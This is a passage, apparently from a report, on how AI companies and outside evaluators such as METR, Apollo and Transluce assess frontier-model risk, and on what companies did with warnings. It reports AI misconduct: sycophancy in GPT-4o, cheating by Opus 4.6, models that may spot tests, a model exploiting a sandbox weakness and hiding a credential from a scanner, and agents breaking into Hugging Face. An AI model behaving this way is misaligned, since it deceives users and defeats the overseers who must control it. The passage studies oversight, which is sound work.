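The pilot report of October 2025 had three sets of readers with different stakes and access. Its four authors worked for Anthropic, as did the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had the same information as the authors but hadn't written the report. That team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. METR had the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's critique, and answers to its questions.

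All three agreed that the risk was very low. According to Bowman, the internal team objected to some of the framing. METR mainly objected that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals without ever writing about them, in which case tests that relied on reading its reasoning would miss the problem. METR considered this unlikely in a model this limited.

METR's most useful contribution came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about training that penalises a model for writing down harmful thoughts. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people and automated monitors read that text for signs of bad intentions. A model trained this way may learn to leave harmful thoughts out while still acting on them. Anthropic at first replied that there had been a negligible amount of this training.

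METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts that METR asked for details, and that Anthropic investigated and found the amount might not have been negligible after all. Anthropic then revised its report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* quotes an admission of "internal miscommunications" on the subject that became clear only when METR asked.

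This episode fits neither simple view of builders judging their own systems. The authors had nearly unlimited access and were still wrong about how their own company had trained the model. The internal reviewers had the same access and evidently hadn't pointed out the mistake. Yet nothing in the episode suggests bad faith, since Anthropic found the correct answer itself once somebody asked. In a large company, one team may know a fact that another needs, and an outsider who takes nothing for granted may be the first to ask for it.

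The error was in the reassuring direction, and people have less reason to check a reassuring answer. Failing to check for that reason would be mild motivated reasoning, but a single case isn't enough to distinguish it from an ordinary mix-up.

METR could verify only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's written answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates mattered because the risk report's argument relied partly on the earlier models' safety record.

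### The March 2026 review

Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but was more critical of the reasoning behind it.

METR's main complaint was about Anthropic's tests of whether the model had bad goals. These tests put the model in invented situations where it could misbehave. METR expected that a model could often tell that such a situation was artificial, and might then behave better. It wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how much it mattered.

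METR also had its own evidence that the tests missed some misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could handle, it caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though METR warned that it had not used identical methods for the two. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. The cheating was not dangerous in itself, but it suggested that other misbehaviour might have escaped Anthropic's notice. METR ended up "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

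#### What more information did to the disagreement

METR withdrew some of its objections as it learned more. In March, it dropped several criticisms after Anthropic privately explained its results. In one case, Anthropic had reported, without giving a score, that a test of sabotage skills hadn't drawn out the model's full ability. METR dropped the issue after Anthropic told it the score was low. During the pilot, METR's list of issues also shrank from 23 in an earlier draft to 12, partly because Anthropic had answered its points and revised the report.

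But more information also led METR to raise new objections. In March it knew about the staff survey mainly from the system card, and made one minor criticism of how Anthropic had summarised it. For the May review it saw the questions themselves and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found the missing answer, the leading title and the lack of any option below 50%. Separately, Anthropic admitted to flaws in one of its sabotage experiments that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had flaws nobody had caught.

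A lack of information therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Much of what METR learned made Anthropic's argument look weaker, even when it did not change the conclusion.

### Where the readers agreed and differed

| Report | Reader | Is the risk very low? | Main doubt about the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Authors | Yes, but not negligible | Too little understanding to give a probability |
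| | Internal stress-testing team | Agreed | Some framing |
| | METR | Agreed | Bad goals might never show up in written reasoning |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, reviewed March 2026 | METR | Agreed | Model may recognise tests; weak evidence on the limits of its abilities |
| Opus 4.6 automated research, reviewed May 2026 | METR | Agreed | Staff survey can't support the conclusion |

METR's ratings of individual claims give a rougher but more detailed picture. The figures below are totals for all the claims in its summary tables. The May figures come from the second version of the review, which allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections.

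| METR review | Claims rated | Agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain | Significant issue with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 14 of 36 claims, though it rejected none of them. It fully agreed with 14 of 16 claims in the first of the two sabotage reports, but with 9 of 15 in the second.

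Part of that fall comes from when METR rated each report. The October ratings apply to a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR's comments, while the March ratings apply to the report as METR first received it. After Anthropic revised the second report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. The rest of the fall probably comes from differences between the models. Opus 4 was so unreliable at long tasks that a loose argument was enough, but Opus 4.6 was more capable, so its report had to rely more on the same kinds of argument.

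### Rivals as testers

METR has little to gain from either verdict. A competitor has a clear stake opposed to the builder's, because it may win customers if the builder's model looks dangerous.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own models in its simulations. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly about how readily they helped with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, refusing up to 70% of the time in one test. This made them less likely to state falsehoods but also less useful.

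Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than the same praise from OpenAI would have been, because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. Each company's criticisms of the other's models deserve more caution, because each used tests it had developed while working on its own models and may have trained those models to avoid exactly the faults the tests detect. A rival's model would then do worse for reasons unrelated to safety.

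The arrangement also gave both companies a reason to be polite, because each knew the other was about to publish findings about its models and both would suffer if the public came to distrust AI in general. A rival has the strongest incentive to find fault when it has nothing to fear in return. Rivals know more than most outsiders about building and testing frontier models, but they are also the people a company is least willing to show its training methods. Neither company could check the other's internal safeguards in this way.

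### Agreement without an answer key

Three reviews, all by METR and all of Anthropic's work, are too few to estimate how much an AI company's stake in the outcome distorts its judgement. Anthropic also volunteered for the reviews, inviting METR in on terms that included a right to veto publication. A company that expected a harsh verdict might not have done so. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust, a body that helps to govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when the report came out.

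The evidence is becoming a little broader. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's early 2026 pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR has also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring directly, instead of relying only on the company's account of it, and describes this work in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

The agreement on the overall conclusion is also weaker evidence of unbiased judgment than it looks. The models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and biased and unbiased judges will agree on an easy case. In the threshold model, the insider's bias did harm only when a system was dangerous, and METR has yet to review a report on a model that it thought was dangerous. METR's reviews also drew on evidence that Anthropic supplied, so they were not fully independent.

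No one can check the verdicts against the truth, because a few months without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the risk were one in 20 as if it were one in a million. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but by then it was assessing more capable models, so the change doesn't show whether the earlier rating was right.

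The February report listed real-time filters among the safeguards that kept the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retrospectively raised its assessment of that risk, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Contractors are a far smaller danger than the general public, so the original rating may not have been far wrong. But the staff who wrote the February report were mistaken about their own safeguards, as those who wrote the pilot report had been about the company's model training. METR had not reviewed the sections on weapons, so nobody knows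 whether its questions would have uncovered this mistake too.

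## What AI companies did with warnings from inside and outside

A warning makes a system safer only if someone acts on it. Merck's staff calculated the death rates on rofecoxib early, and Cruise's staff knew within hours that their car had dragged a pedestrian, but managers decided how to respond. AI companies face similar decisions. OpenAI has described in some detail how it released one model despite its testers' unease and withdrew another from use by its own staff.

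### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw it on Monday. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why its checks had failed.

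Those checks included automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests mostly looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but didn't test for it specifically before launch.

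OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. In the update, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy. It also uses these ratings to measure success in user trials. A model that has learned to please the people who rate it will do well in such a trial, even if it has other faults. The testers' impressions deserved more weight because they didn't depend on the ratings.

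OpenAI's own testers noticed something that the measurements had missed, as defenders of insider judgement would expect. It is less clear that OpenAI overruled them because it had a stake in the outcome. Models often seem odd during development, and it is hard to tell exactly what is wrong, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. OpenAI didn't say how often its testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often had, their unease was weak evidence at the time.

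Still, OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". In terms of the threshold model, the alarm threshold was high because release was the default. People with doubts had to make a case against it, and a vague feeling was unlikely to be enough.

OpenAI had mainly used its tests for deception and false statements to track progress, but it promised to start treating such problems as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would block launches because of testers' impressions, even when the numbers looked good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has done so, because the public would probably never learn of a launch that testers stopped.

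### A model that OpenAI took away from its own staff

The second account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, so it was valuable to the company. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored what happened.

The model got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, although the task instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet), then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised a login credential so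 that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught none of these incidents. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. OpenAI then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

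OpenAI could not have kept all of this secret, because other people had seen the GitHub post before the company closed it, and some had copied the method. But outsiders had no obvious way to learn about the disguised credential, so the company disclosed more than it had to. The episode is good evidence that a builder can find a serious fault in its own valuable product, stop using it and tell the public.

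The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It rated everything they missed as low severity. One of these misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model could stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. An outside assessor might have rated that as more severe, since only luck prevented the damage.

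Several differences could explain why OpenAI stopped this time. The warning consisted of recorded actions rather than a feeling, so it was harder to interpret in a reassuring way. The model had few users and no public launch to postpone, so pausing was probably easier. OpenAI may also have learned from GPT-4o. With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

### How often companies respond to outside findings

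For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 outside evaluation reports, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public signs that anybody had acted on the reports.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
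| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, with a qualifying company response | 25 (14%) |
| Of these, without one | 154 (86%) |

An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern a model or developer that readers could identify, and point to a possible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. The last condition makes the count harder for companies to dismiss, because they had already said that such hazards matter. Casper and colleagues set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

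A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. A company that read about a weakness, fixed it and announced only that its next model was "more robust" would be counted as not having responded.

The 86% is therefore not the share of warnings that companies ignored. They may have fixed some problems quietly, perhaps to avoid alerting attackers. They may have known about others already, or replaced the model before the report came out. Some findings may have been wrong. Companies also had only about three months to respond to the latest reports before the study appeared. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings, and the published figure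 would still be 86%.

The coding also involved judgement, and a coder who expects companies to dismiss outside findings might set a higher bar for a "proportionate" response, just as unblinded assessors in clinical trials see what they expect. The figure can't show whether companies listen less to outsiders than to their own staff, because nobody has a similar count for internal warnings.

The study shows how little outsiders can verify. Governments didn't make up for this. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases led to binding action.

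#### Fixes that nobody outside could check

Even after a company responds publicly to a warning, it may remain unclear whether the problem has been resolved. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours trying to get around the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

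That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its models internally. METR reported weaknesses in the version it examined. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it had patched the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but that METR had not checked this.

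In both cases the warning seems to have changed something. But the builder judged whether the change was good enough, so any bias in its judgement could have affected that decision instead of the original test.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

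OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

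*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the researchers responded in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

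Two weeks later, according to EconoTimes, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The lost messages could have shown whether there was a serious breach, so their absence makes it harder for either side to support its account.

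The two accounts of Korbak's case conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have accepted his speaking to METR but objected to what he sent or how he sent it. Neither side has published the facts needed to judge whether that was a fair reason. OpenAI has not disclosed what information was involved, who received it, or which rule forbade sharing it. It is also unclear whether staff who broke the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety kept their jobs, as nine of the 18 Uber operators did after breaking the phone rule. How OpenAI treated such staff would be the best evidence for or against retaliation.

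OpenAI has faced similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, one from a safety team and one who had spent time on that team, as Woo and Palazzolo (2024) reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Earlier in 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The repeated disputes don't show whether any one dismissal was really for the stated reason, because people who raise concerns can also break rules, and a company that wants them gone can usually find a rule they have broken.

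The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which contacts with outside evaluators are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer. The letter expressed this fear, and also the fear that OpenAI would use the affair to limit METR's access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had complained to Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. All four had left the company on bad terms or with serious doubts about it, so their accounts need the same caution as OpenAI's. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but gave no date.

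### Commitments that gave way near a release

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model proves dangerous. These frameworks are meant to oblige a company to act on a warning, so that a manager who wants to launch can't simply weigh it against the launch date. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes four cases in which this didn't work as intended. She writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that looks for broken commitments, so her cases are not a representative sample.

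| Company | Commitment | What happened | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model reaches "High" ability in cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at that level, in February 2026 with measures that it conceded might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule applied only to models that can also act alone for long periods |
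| Google | Run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | Updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026, and its score on a reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro | The evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. It later added that it had run further tests |
| xAI | Not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week after publishing the rule in August 2025 | The limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding |
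| Anthropic | Pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | Dropped the commitment in February 2026 | It could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" |

OpenAI, Google and xAI all denied that the rule covered the case. Some of these replies may be right, but OpenAI read the rule as requiring safeguards only if a model can act alone for long periods, and it also said it had no robust way to measure that. A week after Google's first reply, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the Deep Think update had been running on a new model. This made the reply harder to believe.

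Vague rules leave a lot of room for such arguments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and the commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A precise limit leaves less room for argument but doesn't eliminate it. xAI could not dispute that 71.9% exceeded its limit of 50%, so it argued about which models the limit covered.

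Anthropic changed its rule openly instead of reinterpreting it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models lacked certain abilities. Any model that had them would have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Insiders rarely say so directly that a company's interests put pressure on its safety judgments. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But people are poor judges of their own bias, as the agents in the E-Settle experiment were. He was also explaining why the company had dropped the rule, which gave him a reason to emphasise the pressure rather than its effects.

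His account suggests that the more a company must give up when a test shows danger, the more reason it has to want a reassuring result. Removing that penalty may lead the company to judge its system more honestly, but it also means that less happens when the result is bad.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

Cases like these can show that something happens at all. Karnofsky's testimony is evidence that people inside a careful company felt pressure, and the 2026 pause shows that a builder has voluntarily stopped a valuable model. Cases can also show how a decision went wrong, as the GPT-4o account does.

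Outsiders can't tell from public cases how often companies mishandle warnings. Suppose that testers at two companies each raise 100 warnings in a year, and one company overrides five while the other overrides 50. If only five overrides become public at each, the two companies look the same to outsiders. To work out a rate, outsiders would need to know about every warning, including those that quietly delayed a launch and those that employees were too nervous to raise.

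Most of that information stays inside the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. System cards include only the evaluations a developer chooses to cite. The public knows about the GPT-4o testers' unease because the update failed publicly within days and OpenAI decided to explain why. If the new version had been only slightly too flattering, the company might never have withdrawn it, and the testers' doubts would probably have stayed private.

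## Proposals for separating builders from overseers in AI

Outsiders cannot see much of what an AI company does with a warning, so reformers want to give overseers who depend less on the company better access to the evidence. Their proposals differ in who picks the overseer, who pays, who decides what the overseer can see, and who can stop the overseer from publishing. A company can bias the verdict by controlling just one or two of these decisions. In Gujarat, picking and paying their auditors was enough for plants to get favourable reports.

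### Safety units inside the company

The mildest proposal keeps overseers on the company's payroll but lets them report directly to the board, bypassing managers who want to launch. The overseers keep their access and expertise, and the board can hear warnings that a manager would rather not pass on. This might have helped at Merck and Cruise, where staff had spotted the problem early. It helps less when internal overseers miss the same things as the builders, as Anthropic's stress-testing team did with the mistake about Opus 4's training.

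OpenAI, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee, made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure. One gives directors an unusual legal duty to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not its shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring. The duty limits the reasons directors can give for a decision. It is less likely to change what they hope the evidence will show, since the agents in the E-Settle experiment favoured their clients even when they were paid a flat fee.

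A company's managers can also reorganise its overseers themselves. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

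Aviation has tested this arrangement for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft designs meet the rules, while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, when it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to results that a whistleblower later gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

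The FAA itself interviewed 32 of these employees in 2021, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. Boeing then changed who managed these employees. In 2024 an expert panel set up by Congress found that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

The surveys measured how much pressure people felt but didn't show whether it led them to approve unsafe designs. They also had no comparison group of inspectors on a government salary, who might report pressure too. But the results make it hard to believe that a formal right to say no is enough while the builder sets the reviewer's pay. An AI company that wanted a stronger internal unit could let the board set the unit's budget and approve any dismissal from it.

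### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outsider who has the same access as an insider should be a better check. In the threshold model, adding a neutral judge who had all the insider's evidence cut the share of dangers missed from 42% to 16%.

US nuclear regulators have used a version of this for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors full-time at power plants. It selects and pays them, largely from fees it charges the industry. Its long-standing rules give inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission publishes its inspection reports and can order a plant to shut down.

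In September 2026, after details emerged about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access", as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed the idea.

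More than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation groups responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and offer no payment that depends on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
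3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect things such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and the evaluators' funding continues even after such findings.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including the same systems, data and offices, and candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

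Many of the signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they stand to gain if companies adopt it. They stand to gain less from the strictest conditions, which could make companies less willing to let them in.

#### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the evaluators' own announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

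| Evaluator | What it will assess | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by examining the inside of the models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
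| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, and no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of who controls what. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

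That last term gives the board information that managers can't filter. But Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and critics think the same of access across the whole programme.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

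Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. One fair reason is that someone chatting over lunch may be wrong about another team's work. But the rule lets OpenAI decide which remarks become evidence, and managers learn from a request for confirmation that somebody raised the subject. Because the list of approved employees is short, they might guess who it was. Some staff may say less after the dismissal of METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

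METR discovered the mistake about Opus 4's training by asking unplanned questions. Evaluators who can speak only to approved people about an agreed subject have fewer chances to find such mistakes.

Scope may prove a bigger limitation than access, because even good evaluators will not find dangers that lie outside the agreed scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. METR has more freedom to decide what to look for, but only within one training run.

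Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing capable evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work. That would make it second-party evaluation, which may make OpenAI's models safer but gives outsiders little independent evidence.

A bigger test comes next. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

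### What a company can keep out of print

In medicine, most of the advantage of sponsored drugs probably arose after the trials, when someone chose which results to publish. The right to block a report may therefore matter as much as the quality of the testing. Outside evaluators of AI have worked under very different terms.

| Work | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Veto the review |
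| METR's report on AI agents inside four companies, May 2026 | Decide which of its own non-public evidence could appear |
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the whole post, and legally block conclusions based on non-public information |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
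| Transluce's work at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Ask for redactions, and exclude all results on internal-only models |

The terms didn't improve steadily. METR said the four companies in the May report had no editorial control, but a month later OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only about confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR defended such reviews in general, arguing that developers can share more technical detail if they can check that none of it leaks, but it told readers not to treat this evaluation as robust formal oversight.

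That warning was sensible because a veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it. Evaluators who expect the company to object may soften their wording in advance. A veto also leaves readers unable to tell whether they are seeing all the reports or only those favorable to the company.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating what is missing. In August 2026, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A reader who trusts METR then knows roughly how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material. Apollo's and Transluce's agreements give them a similar right to state what is missing.

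The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI's long-horizon model escaped its sandbox while only staff had access to it. Under Transluce's terms, the board would hear about a fault in such a model but the public would not.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is one of seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that developers can fix a weakness before attackers learn about it. Without a deadline, though, the delay could last until after the launch that the finding should have influenced.

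### Licensed verifiers and graded audits

A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Some lawmakers would instead require or reward checks by state-licensed private firms, which they call independent verification organisations. The state would set the safety outcomes, and the firms would compete to certify that developers meet them. Supporters argue that specialists understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

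AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. Virginia has ordered a study, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

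The main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier. In Gujarat, certification and compulsory rotation didn't keep auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them, which is strong evidence for this objection.

Letting developers choose their verifiers can do damage even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers are each as skilled as the neutral outsider in the threshold model, who wrongly passes 31% of dangerous systems, and that their errors are independent. A developer that could quietly try all five and publish only the most favorable verdict would get a certificate for 84% of dangerous systems. Recording every engagement in a public register before work starts would expose this practice, much as trial registration exposes missing trials.

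The fullest plan for such checks comes from Brundage and colleagues, who propose four levels of audit. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
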